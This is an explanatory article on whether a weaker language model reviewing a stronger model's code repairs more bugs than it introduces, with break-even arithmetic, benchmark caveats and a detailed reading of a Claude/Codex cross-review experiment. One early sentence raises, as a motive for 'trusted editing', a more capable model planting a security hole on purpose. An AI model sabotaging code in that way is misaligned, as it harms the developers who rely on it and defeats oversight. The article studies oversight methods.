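# Whether a weaker model can repair a stronger model's flawed output without adding new bugs

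## What it means for a weaker model to repair a stronger model's work

Large language models write a great deal of software, and some of it is wrong. One response is to have another model correct it. A weaker model can do this for a stronger one, although people usually think of the reverse. "Weaker" means only that the model solves fewer of the tasks in question when it works alone. The stronger model writes a draft. The weaker model reads the draft alongside the task, may write a critique, and returns its own version, which replaces the draft. Nobody goes back to the draft afterwards, so the weaker model's changes are final, whether they remove the stronger model's errors or add new ones to code that worked.

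Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using two coding systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5. The reviewing model receives a programming problem and the other model's solution. It is instructed to look for bugs, wrong logic, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, then output the original program if it is correct or an improved one if not. It cannot run anything, and it sends no comments back to the model that wrote the solution.

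The obvious reason to give a weaker model this job is cost. Small models tend to be cheap, so a team might afford a second pass from one on everything it produces. But using a weaker reviewer doesn't always save money. When Xiang and colleagues sent Claude's drafts to Codex, the weaker of the two on their problems, the review added about $0.16 and 32 seconds per task. Sending the same drafts back to Claude cost about the same and took about 50 seconds.

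Another reason is the hope that a model with different training will notice different things. Models do treat each other's code differently, but some of the difference is a matter of taste. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) had five models apply the same requested change to functions that already passed their tests, some written by the editing model itself and some by the other four. Four of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. In 14 of 16 pairings, these four made larger edits to another model's code than to their own, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not follow the pattern. In one case, a small model making an unrelated change also renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td`, which reflected a different preference but repaired nothing.

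The remaining reason is that a developer may know a weaker model well and trust its behavior more than that of a newer, more capable system, which might, say, plant a security hole on purpose. *Generate-Feedback-Refine* (Pan, Phang and colleagues) gives the oversight of stronger models as a motive for studying feedback from weaker ones. The term "trusted editing" comes from research on overseeing models that their developers do not trust.

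### Finding, deciding, writing

An editor has to do three separate things: find where the draft departs from what the task requires, decide whether the evidence of an error is strong enough to justify changing the code, and write a change that removes the error without breaking anything else. A model may manage one of these and fail at another. It might detect that a loop stops one step early in an algorithm it could never have written, or correctly flag a line and then replace it with something worse.

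The decision whether to intervene is the step that study designs most easily hide. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the reviewer always outputs a program, so its decision shows only in whether that program differs from the draft. They suspect that Codex overused the chance to rewrite, and suggest first asking a reviewer whether to intervene.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) separates finding a bug from deciding whether to edit. It gave coding agents (models that can open files, run commands and edit on their own) 200 reports of bugs that were no longer in the code, so the right response was to change nothing. With only the report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first, which should help with finding, left Sonnet's rate almost unchanged at 65.5%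 and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's to 47.5%. When the instruction also said that "no change" was an acceptable result, the rates rose to 80.5% and 88.5%. So the agents could often establish that the bug was gone, but still edited the code unless told they didn't have to. However, when the code contained a partial or incorrect fix, the same wording made both agents more likely to leave the fault in place.

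The writing step can go wrong even when it fixes the bug. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) cites a debugging benchmark on which GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76% of the tasks, but only 40% of the lines it edited were necessary. The rest were unrequested changes, each of which could break something else.

### What an editor is allowed to do

Studies differ on whether the editor may return the draft unchanged. Xiang and colleagues explicitly allow it. Zhan and colleagues tested how often models invent bugs by asking them to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, a request that implies something is wrong. The output format also affects how an editor can decline to make changes. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026), an editor that proposed one change at a time could answer "None", while an editor that had to output the whole file could decline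 only by copying it exactly.

Editors differ in whether they can run the code or see the results of running it. Xiang and colleagues use the term static review for reading code without running it, which resembles what a human reviewer does before any automated checks start. In the favourable condition tested by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents worked inside a repository where they could run the test suite and read the history of changes. The self-repair exercise in *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) falls between these two. The model receives its wrong program, a test the program failed and the resulting error, so it already knows that a fault exists and has a good clue to where.

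A model can repair a program by editing lines or by rewriting the whole file. In a line edit, the model typically quotes a passage and supplies its replacement. A script then makes the swap, or leaves the file unchanged if it cannot find the passage. Wang-Lin and colleagues found that, with two small models, these search-and-replace edits broke working programs more often than whole-file rewrites did. This is surprising because a rewrite puts every working line at risk. However, the prompts differed in more than format. The line editor had to fix only the most important bug in each round, so the result does not settle which format is safer in general.

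### One function, three edits

Suppose the stronger model has written this function for the median, which is the middle value of a sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries.

```python
def median(values):
    if not values:
        return None
    ordered = sorted(values)
    n = len(ordered)
    mid = n // 2
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[mid]
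    left, right = ordered[mid], ordered[mid + 1]
    return (left + right) / 2
```

The two lines after the header return `None` for an empty list, which has no median, instead of letting the function crash. The branch for odd lengths works. The bug is in the ninth line. Python counts positions from zero, so the middle pair in a list of four is at positions 1 and 2, but the draft reads positions 2 and 3.

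Three weaker models might edit the code as follows. The first changes only the ninth line, to read `ordered[mid - 1], ordered[mid]`. The second sees that even lengths give wrong results, attributes the error to the midpoint, and changes the sixth line to `mid = n // 2 - 1`. This repairs the even case, but the odd branch uses the same midpoint and now returns the wrong entry. The third corrects the ninth line but also deletes the guard as clutter.

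| Test | Draft | Index corrected | Midpoint shifted | Guard deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[4, 1, 3, 2]` gives 2.5 | fails (3.5) | passes | passes | passes |
| `[5, 1, 3]` gives 3 | passes | passes | fails (1) | passes |
| `[7]` gives 7 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| `[]` gives `None` | passes | passes | passes | fails (crash) |

Only the corrected index gives a correct program, but with fewer tests, a wrong repair could also get a perfect score. Deleting the guard would get one if the tests left out the empty list. Shifting the midpoint would get one if they left out `[5, 1, 3]`, because in a list of one the shifted midpoint is −1, which Python treats as the index of the last entry, and that is the only entry.

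A model can break a working program while reviewing it. Xiang and colleagues describe how Codex reviewed its own passing solution and removed a range check that protected an edge case, and the program then failed.

### How tests score an edit

Nearly all the evidence on code comes from automatic tests, usually scored all or nothing. Wang-Lin and colleagues, for instance, count a program as correct only if it passes every hidden test within the time limit. The tests are hidden so that a model cannot tailor its code to them.

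*Longtail-SWE* (2026) defines two sets of tests for changes to existing software by running the same tests before and after a known good fix. Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it must start passing, while those that pass both times must keep passing. In the table above, the four-entry list belongs to the first set and the rest to the second. A solution has to satisfy both sets. However, "before" refers to the original software, not the stronger model's draft. If the draft fixed the reported bug and the editor then undid the fix, the failure appears among the tests that should have started passing, and only a comparison with the draft's own score shows that the editor caused it.

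All-or-nothing scoring also misses some of the bugs an editor adds. Shifting the midpoint and deleting the guard each introduce a new bug, but the program is faulty both before and after the edit, so both count only as failed repairs. Neither affects the damage rate, which is the share of correct drafts that are faulty after editing. If the ninth line had been right from the start, deleting the guard would have counted as damage.

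Four benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, come up repeatedly in this research:

- LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems with their release dates, so that evaluators can pick problems newer than a model's training data; Jain and colleagues report about 17 tests per problem.
- SWE-bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) present in *SWE-Bench Pro*, has 1,865 tasks from 41 real code repositories. It is a harder successor to SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects.
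- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) comes from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. It holds 974 short Python tasks at entry level, with three tests each according to *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024).
- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Scoring there means comparing a final number with the known answer.

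Passing the tests is limited evidence that code is correct. MBPP's three tests per problem leave little room for edge cases, and the usual set-up includes them in the prompt, as *Dr. Boot* (2025) points out. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers modified, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), so a patch can break something that an existing test would have caught. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 speed improvements that coding agents had written and maintainers had accepted, and found that 14 changed how the software behaved on inputs that no test covered.

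Human reviewers are stricter than automated tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three projects reviewed AI-written patches that had passed these tests and would have rejected roughly half. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had already merged. Some objections were about style, but others were about patches that broke other code.

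Tests can also err in the opposite direction. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the public part of SWE-bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass. Others have tests that require details the task never mentioned, so they reject working programs and can make a good edit look like damage. Thin tests are probably the bigger worry for guards and rare branches, because a small test suite is least likely to exercise the code for unusual inputs and so may not catch an editor deleting it.

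### Which model is the weaker one

Neither price nor release date reliably shows which of two models is weaker. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, succeeded on 84.4% of repair tasks at the first attempt. GPT-5.5, released about a year later, succeeded on 82.3% at high reasoning effort, and GPT-5 on 71.3% at the same setting. Choosing Sonnet 3.7 as the weaker editor because of its age would therefore have been a mistake, at least in a pairing with GPT-5.

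Which model is stronger can also depend on the code. Deng and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nearly tied on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, solving 42.7% and 41.8%. On tasks from start-ups' private code, GPT-5 solved 15.7% and Sonnet 4 solved 9.1%.

Which model is stronger can also depend on the task. Jain and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus did relatively better at predicting the correct output for a given input than at writing programs, and that it overtook GPT-4 at prediction. Noticing that a program returns the wrong output depends largely on knowing the right one, so a model that ranks lower at writing programs doesn't necessarily rank lower at checking them.

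## How repairs and damage add up

Suppose that a stronger model writes a batch of drafts and a share p of them are correct. A weaker editor then goes through the whole batch. It repairs a share r of the faulty drafts, which make up 1 − p of the batch, so repairs add (1 − p)r to the success rate. It also breaks a share d of the correct drafts, which takes away pd. Drafts that stay correct or stay faulty leave the count where it was. So:

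change in success rate = (1 − p)r − pd

This is bookkeeping and not a theory about models, as Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out. It holds exactly for any batch in which somebody has scored every draft before and after the edit by the same rule. Setting the change to zero and rearranging gives the break-even condition. Editing helps only if:

r > d × p/(1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of correct drafts for each faulty one. At p = 0.75 it is 3, so an editor that breaks 2% of correct drafts must repair more than 6% of faulty ones to increase the number of correct drafts. At p = 0.95 it is 19, and the same editor must repair more than 38%. Since an editor can repair at most 100% of faulty drafts, a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, guarantees a net loss at p = 0.95.

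For example, an editor that repairs 40% of faulty drafts and breaks 3% of correct ones might receive 1,000 drafts from writers of different quality.

| Baseline p | Faulty drafts | Repairs | Correct drafts | Breakages | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 250 | 100 | 750 | 22.5 | +77.5 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 40 | 900 | 27 | +13 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 20 | 950 | 28.5 | −8.5 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 4 | 990 | 29.7 | −25.7 |

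The same editor can raise the accuracy of a writer that is right 90% of the time and lower the accuracy of one that is right 95% of the time. It stops helping when the writer's accuracy, p, reaches r/(r + d), where r is the share of wrong outputs the editor repairs and d is the share of correct outputs it breaks. Here that point is about 93%. A team that tested its editor on one model and then upgraded the writer could go from a gain to a loss without changing the editor.

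The table treats breaking working code as no worse than missing a repair. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) adds a weight for cases where it is worse. If breaking working code counts twice as much as leaving a bug in place, the required repair rate doubles and the crossover drops to about 87%, so this editor would no longer be worth using on the 90% writer.

Measured rates can produce the same reversal. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions and then asked them again, so each model edited its own work. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B broke 8.3% of its correct answers and repaired 44.9% of its wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo broke only 3.2% of its correct answers, yet its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. It repaired 23.9% of its wrong answers but needed to repair about 47% to offset the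 damage. If Llama had edited GPT-4 Turbo's answers at the rates it showed on its own, accuracy would have dropped to about 89%. This calculation assumes that an editor's rates stay the same when it edits another model's work.

### What before-and-after totals conceal

Many studies report only accuracy before and after editing, which gives the difference between repairs and breakages but neither number. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-cited paper, reports that GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly at first and 183 after one round of correcting itself. Reitich calculates that GPT-4 made between 0 and 9 repairs and between 8 and 17 breakages, because only nine answers were wrong to begin with and breakages must exceed repairs by eight. The damage rate is therefore between about 4% and 9%, but the repair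 rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

The number of repairs can sometimes be worked out from how the experiment was run. In a second run, Huang and colleagues used the known answers to stop GPT-4 from revising anything already correct, and the score rose from 191 to 195. GPT-4 could not break any correct answers in that run, so it must have repaired exactly four wrong ones.

A nearly unchanged total can mean that few answers changed, or that repairs and breakages nearly cancelled out. Zhang checked the individual answers of two models on the 1,319 problems of the GSM8K test set. OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 correct answers to 1,216, with 27 repairs and 31 breakages. Much of Phi's reasoning hit a length limit in both rounds, so its counts describe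 the model under that limit.

### Flagging and editing

Each rate is the product of two chances. If "flagged" means that the editor decides to change a draft, then:

- r = (chance that it flags a faulty draft) × (chance that its edit repairs a flagged fault)
- d = (chance that it flags a correct draft) × (chance that its edit breaks a flagged correct draft)

An editor that repairs 40% of faulty drafts (r) and breaks 3% of correct ones (d) might flag 80% of the faulty drafts and repair half of those, and flag 10% of the correct drafts and break 30% of those. Halving its false alarms would cut d to 1.5% without changing r. When 95% of drafts are already correct (p = 0.95), this would turn the editor's net loss into a small gain.

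If an editor flagged every draft and wrote its own program from scratch each time, success after editing would equal the editor's own success rate. A weaker model's rate is by definition lower than the writer's, so a weaker editor can improve on the writer's success rate only if it leaves most drafts alone or keeps most of what is in them.

There is some evidence that finding mistakes is harder than correcting them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave models the location of a mistake and had them redo the work from there. On a word-sorting task, this repaired 23.5% of wrong answers and broke 11.1% of right ones. With a randomly chosen location, the figures were 11.8% and 15.6%. They conclude that identifying mistakes is the main bottleneck. However, breaking one right answer in nine would still do more harm than good when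 baseline accuracy is high.

A single accuracy figure for the editor's verdicts is not very useful, because when 95% of drafts are correct, an editor that approves everything is right 95% of the time and repairs nothing. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) therefore reports separately the share of wrong answers that a model flags and the share of correct answers that it preserves. The models it tested could not reliably recognize their correct answers, and over several rounds of self-correction they broke more answers than they fixed.

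But the two chances have to be measured in the same pass. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured them with separate prompts, and the results can't be multiplied together. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10.1% of its wrong answers as wrong when asked for a verdict, but corrected 29.1% when asked to check and fix them. GPT-3.5 identified 81.5% and corrected 26.8%. Haiku probably repaired some answers by solving the problem again, without noticing an error. A model's verdicts on drafts are therefore a poor predictor of how it will edit them.

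A separate program can also decide whether a model should revise its answer. Zhang trained classifiers to do this from the first answer alone. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But on a causal-reasoning benchmark, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory.

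### Are a stronger writer's errors harder to fix?

So far the writer's strength has affected only p, but it may also affect r. A stronger model gets the easy parts right, so its remaining errors could be the ones a weaker model is least able to find or fix. If so, a stronger writer would raise the repair rate the editor needs and lower the rate it achieves.

The best evidence for this is about flagging wrong solutions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solution-writing model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems.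 Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models make more surface errors in their solutions, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tend to carry an early mistake through consistently.

If the chance of repairing a flagged fault stayed the same, a fourfold drop would cut an editor's r from 40% on the weaker writer to 10% on the stronger one. At p = 0.95, the editor would then do more harm than good if it broke more than about one correct draft in 190. However, the checkers accepted correct solutions slightly more often when a stronger model had written them, which should help by lowering d. Acceptance was already high, though, so it had much less room to rise than rejection had to fall.

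The evidence on repair is weaker. On a harder subset of GSM8K, Li found that DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of three models, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make arithmetic mistakes. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and the models classified their own errors. Yang and colleagues found no consistent pattern. From the small to the large version, the repair rate on GSM8K fell from 14.5% to 7.5% for Qwen2.5 but rose from 44.9% to 48.1% for Llama 3. In both studies, every model edited its own answers, so the results cannot separate the effect of the writer's strength from that of the editor's.

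Self-correction results may also understate how well a different model could repair the same output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to errors in their own output and to errors from outside, and reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for their own. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own mathematical solutions more reliably than they had written them, which suggests more directly that a checker may not need to be as strong as the writer. But the judging score credits approving correct steps as well as catching wrong ones, and no model in the study judged a stronger model's work.

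A direct test would keep the editor, the prompt and the tasks fixed, vary only the writer, and count repairs. If r stayed level or rose as the writers got stronger, the argument would fail. For example, the stronger model's remaining errors might be careless slips that are rarer but no harder to repair. Or its faulty drafts might be closer to correct, like the median function with one wrong index, so that the editor flags fewer faults but repairs a larger share of those it flags. The test would need errors that each writer made, not bugs that researchers planted. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls for such errors because a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss the ones that a particular writer tends to make.

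### Editing more than once

A team might run the editor repeatedly on its own output. Each pass repairs a share r of the faulty programs and breaks a share d of the correct ones. If r and d stay constant, the share of correct programs approaches r/(r + d), where each pass breaks as many programs as it repairs. This is the crossover from before, at which a single edit makes no net difference, so repeated editing moves every writer's success rate toward it.

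Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that each pass multiplies the remaining distance to the long-run accuracy by 1 − r − d. For the editor in the table, this factor is 0.57. The 90% writer rises to 91.3% after one pass, 92.0% after two, and eventually 93.0%. The 95% writer falls to about 94.2%, then 93.7%, and eventually the same 93.0%, so the writer's quality does not affect the final accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this by setting Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, and every run converged on the same result. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same two-state model and arrive at the break-even condition as a rule for when to run another round.

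The assumption that the rates are constant is the weak point. Suppose an editor repairs 80% of one kind of fault and none of another, and that 100 drafts have one fault each, 50 of each kind. The first pass repairs 40 drafts, so r is 40%. Only 10 of the remaining 60 have the repairable kind, so the second pass repairs 8 and r falls to about 13%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* describes this problem for repeated checks by one model, or by several models with shared blind spots, where the errors that survive the first check are disproportionately those that the checker tends to accept.

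Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama 3 8B, and their formula predicted the results of five rounds fairly well from one. But they tested only models revising their own answers without outside feedback, and they acknowledge that the real process may be much more complex than their theory.

Chaining different models raises a similar difficulty, since the second editor's changes may depend on more than whether the answer it receives is right. Reitich had Mistral answer problems after seeing a worked solution from Llama 3.2, then had Qwen 2.5 check and fix Mistral's answers. Multiplying the rates of the two steps predicted the overall rates roughly correctly on average, but for one group of problems a predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points.

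### Whose rates are they?

Reitich tested how well r and d, measured once, can be treated as properties of the editor. The test used generated arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting. Mistral first solved each problem alone, then solved it again with Llama 3.2's worked solution in view. Reitich estimated r and d on two sets of problems and used the estimates to predict accuracy on a third.

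When the third set had the same mix of levels, using one pair of rates for all problems gave an average error of only 0.8 percentage points. When Reitich reweighted the set so that all the problems came from a single level, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and the worst level in each set was off by 14.1 points on average. The models and their answers did not change. Using separate rates for each level cut these errors to 3.8 and 9.9 points. The first error was small partly by luck, because errors at different levels cancelled out.

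Real benchmarks don't come with difficulty levels, and a substitute is hard to find. Reitich tried six features of GSM8K questions, with Qwen 2.5 choosing between two of Llama 3.2's answers. The number of sentences separated the questions best. For questions of one to three sentences, r was about 14% and d under 1%. For questions of six or more, r was 4% and d 7.5%. Anyone relying on one pair of rates for the whole benchmark would have used the procedure everywhere, including on the long questions, where it did harm. Reitich chose this feature after seeing the results for all six, so the pattern needs checking on new data.

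The repair and damage rates also depend on what the editor is shown. In another of Reitich's experiments, Qwen 2.5 picked from four candidate answers, and shuffling their order raised the estimated repair rate from 25.5% to 34.9% and the damage rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. When an editor was given working MBPP programs, adding another model's material to the prompt more than tripled the number it broke.

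Instructions have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues tried one prompt that told Llama 3 8B to look for errors and another that stressed confidence in its answers. On GSM8K, the error-seeking prompt raised the repair rate from 44.9% to 47.9% and the damage rate from 8.3% to 22.3%, compared with repeating the question. At Llama's baseline accuracy of 71%, that would turn a gain of seven points into a loss of about two. The confidence prompt lowered both rates, to 32.9% and 6.5%. Zhang compared five revision instructions across 11 models on BoolQ. All five reduced average accuracy, the neutral one least, and instructions that pushed harder for a change added more damage than repairs.

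A team therefore needs to measure both rates on the writer, tasks and prompt it will use. This takes many drafts when the writer is strong, because few of them are faulty. At p = 0.95, 1,000 drafts supply only 50 faulty ones from which to estimate r. Li's sample of 30 DeepSeek-Chat errors gave a repair rate of 16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 35%. At that model's baseline accuracy of 94%, the highest damage rate an editor could have without lowering overall accuracy is between about 0.4% and 2.2%.

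## Experiments in which two models edit each other's programs

Xiang and colleagues came closest to directly testing how a weaker model edits a stronger model's programs. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 the same 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, all newer than either model's training data. Working alone, Claude solved 106 problems (91.4%) and Codex solved 83 (71.6%).

Each model then edited its own drafts and the other's in a single pass, without running any code. With the two solo runs, this made six conditions. The drafts were the same programs scored in the solo runs, so a task-by-task comparison shows which programs the editor fixed and which it broke in each pairing.

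| Writer | Editor | Solved before | Solved after | Faulty drafts repaired (r) | Correct drafts broken (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12.3%) |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (2.8%) |
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6.0%) |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) |

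The rates in the last two columns are calculated from the published counts. Xiang and colleagues instead report a "regression rate", which divides breakages by all 116 tasks and so understates how often an editor breaks a correct draft. When Codex edits Claude's drafts, the regression rate is 11.2% and the damage rate is 12.3%. The gap is wider when Codex edits its own drafts (5.2% against 7.2%), because fewer of them were correct.

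Xiang and colleagues used the McNemar test to check whether the split between repairs and breakages was more uneven than coin tosses would be likely to produce. The test leaves out tasks whose result stayed the same. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.001 for Claude editing Codex, 0.022 for Codex editing itself and 0.046 for Codex editing Claude. The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit. With one fewer breakage, the uncorrected p-value for Codex editing Claude would have risen from 0.021 to 0.035, and the corrected one would probably have passed 0.05.

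### Why Codex made Claude's results worse

Codex broke 13 of Claude's working programs, and only 10 others needed repair. Even if Codex had repaired all 10, the number of working programs would have dropped from 106 to 103. Breaking even would have required a repair rate of 130%.

Codex and Claude each repaired three of the ten faulty drafts. They differed only in how many working programs they broke. If Codex had broken only three, as Claude did, its review would have left the score unchanged. On this evidence, a weaker editor has more to gain from leaving working code alone than from getting better at fixing bugs. But ten faulty drafts is a very small sample, and three repairs out of ten are compatible with a true repair rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

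Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already caught most of the errors a reader could find without running the code. Claude took an average of 86 seconds per problem, and Codex took 38.5. Time is a rough measure of checking, since the two systems run on different companies' hardware, but the explanation fits the finding that Claude did not improve its work by reviewing it again.

The experiment also comes close to directly testing whether a stronger writer's errors are harder to fix, because each editor worked on both writers' drafts. Codex repaired 64% of its own faulty drafts and 30% of Claude's. Claude repaired 79% of Codex's and 30% of its own. Both editors repaired a smaller share of Claude's drafts, as expected if a stronger writer's errors are harder to fix. Codex's result is the stronger evidence, because a model that can't see its own mistakes should do worse on its own drafts,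 and Codex did better on them.

The gap may be due to chance, however. If Codex's two repair rates were really equal, a gap at least this large would still appear about 8% of the time. The ten problems Claude failed may also be harder than the 33 Codex failed, and some of Codex's faults may have been trivial. In one repair that Xiang and colleagues describe, the draft failed only because it contained code fences, the marks that chat systems put around a block of code, which the scoring program could not read. Claude removed them and the program passed. Any editor could have done that, and the paper does not report how many such cases there were.

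An editor's record on one writer's drafts can be a poor predictor of its effect on another's. Codex's rates on Claude's drafts imply that its edits stop helping once a writer's baseline passes about 71%. Codex's own baseline is 71.6%, so those rates predict almost no change when it edits its own work, but its edits added 13 points.

The second pass was worth paying for only on Codex's drafts. Claude's review of them cost $0.25 per task, or about $1.40 for each additional problem solved, and Codex's review of its own drafts cost about $0.95 for each. Having Codex edit Claude's drafts cost roughly $18 over the whole set and lost ten working programs. Claude alone cost less than Codex with Claude as editor ($0.23 per task against $0.44) and solved two more problems, so a team that could choose its writer would not have needed an editor.

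### Small edits and rewrites

After reading some of the edits, Xiang and colleagues suggest that good edits repair one detail and keep the original program's structure, while bad ones discard it. They present this as an interpretation and did not measure how often either editor rewrote a program. The six cases they describe do not support this interpretation very well.

| Editor and draft | Change | Size | Result |
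|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on Claude | Sorted list replaced with a heap | Rewrite | Broken |
| Codex on Claude | Component count replaced with a different algorithm | Rewrite | Repaired |
| Codex on Codex | Missing values restored in a segment tree | Small | Repaired |
| Codex on Codex | Range guard deleted from a segment tree | Small | Broken |
| Claude on Codex | Code fences removed | Small | Repaired |
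| Claude on Claude | Handling of optional digits changed | Small | Broken |

The first case is the clearest example of a reviewer breaking a working program. The problem involved the median of a moving window of values. Claude's draft kept the window in sorted order, so the median was always in the middle, and it passed. Codex replaced this with a heap, which gives fast access to the smallest or largest item but not to the middle one. Programmers can solve this kind of problem with heaps, but the method takes more bookkeeping, and Codex's version failed the hidden tests. The reviewer's instructions to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs may have encouraged the change.

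But Codex's other rewrite of a Claude program succeeded. Claude had tried to solve a problem by counting connected components (groups of linked points), and Codex replaced the whole approach with one that worked. A local fix would not have helped, because the idea behind the draft was wrong.

Small edits could also do damage. The range guard that Codex deleted from its own program belonged to a segment tree, which stores summaries of stretches of a list so that a program can update or query them quickly. Xiang and colleagues cite this deletion as typical of Codex's tendency to start over, but by their own description Codex removed only one check and kept the data structure. They also cite the repair that restored segment-tree values as an example of Claude's restraint, but their table of cases lists it as Codex's edit of its own draft. Judging by the descriptions, one of the two rewrites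 repaired the program and the other damaged it, while two of the four small edits made repairs and two did damage. Six hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, but the released data include every draft and edited version, so someone could measure the size of all the changes.

In *Large Language Models for Programming*, Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026) paired 567 failed programs by seven users of Codeforces, a programming-contest site, with each user's own later fix. They then asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1, to fix failed programs while changing as few lines as possible. The models tended to change more lines than the users had. They solved more problems when they ignored the failed program and wrote a new one, even when the user's fix had been small. The models may have seen some of these problems in training, which would favor writing from scratch.

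*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on different tasks. Models that returned only a patch often did worse than models that returned the whole program, partly because small formatting mistakes stopped the patches from applying. Frontier models often failed to repair programs for tasks they could solve from scratch, though they also repaired some for tasks they could not solve.

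Every program in these two studies was faulty, so a rewrite could not break a working one. Rewriting a correct draft carries that risk, which depends on how well the editor programs. Suppose that Codex had returned some of Claude's drafts untouched and replaced the rest with its own programs, which passed at its usual rate of 71.6%. Replacing about 43% of the drafts would have produced the drop that Xiang and colleagues observed. This calculation doesn't establish what Codex did, but it shows that a weaker programmer could cause the loss by starting over too often, without being unusually careless. The harm from rewriting may therefore depend less on the size of the change than on whether the draft already works.

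### How much rests on one experiment

Xiang and colleagues tested one pair of models, once per task, with one prompt. They kept only tasks for which all six conditions produced a scorable program. A prompt with an instruction to keep the draft when in doubt might have lowered the damage rate considerably.

The design also cannot separate the effect of who edits whom from the effect of draft quality, because Claude's drafts gave any editor fewer bugs to fix and more working code to break. Comparing Codex and Claude as editors of the same Claude drafts avoids this problem, and Claude's review was significantly better in that comparison (corrected p = 0.032). But the difference between the two mixed pipelines was not significant (corrected p = 0.14). Claude's drafts edited by Codex passed on 96 problems, and Codex's drafts edited by Claude passed on 104.

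In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang compares the losing arrangement to putting a junior engineer in charge of rewriting a principal engineer's code, and advises developers to always have a more capable model do the reviewing. The warning about juniors fits the data, but the advice goes too far, since Codex improved its own drafts by 13 points without a more capable reviewer. It did so because many of the drafts were wrong and it could repair most of them.

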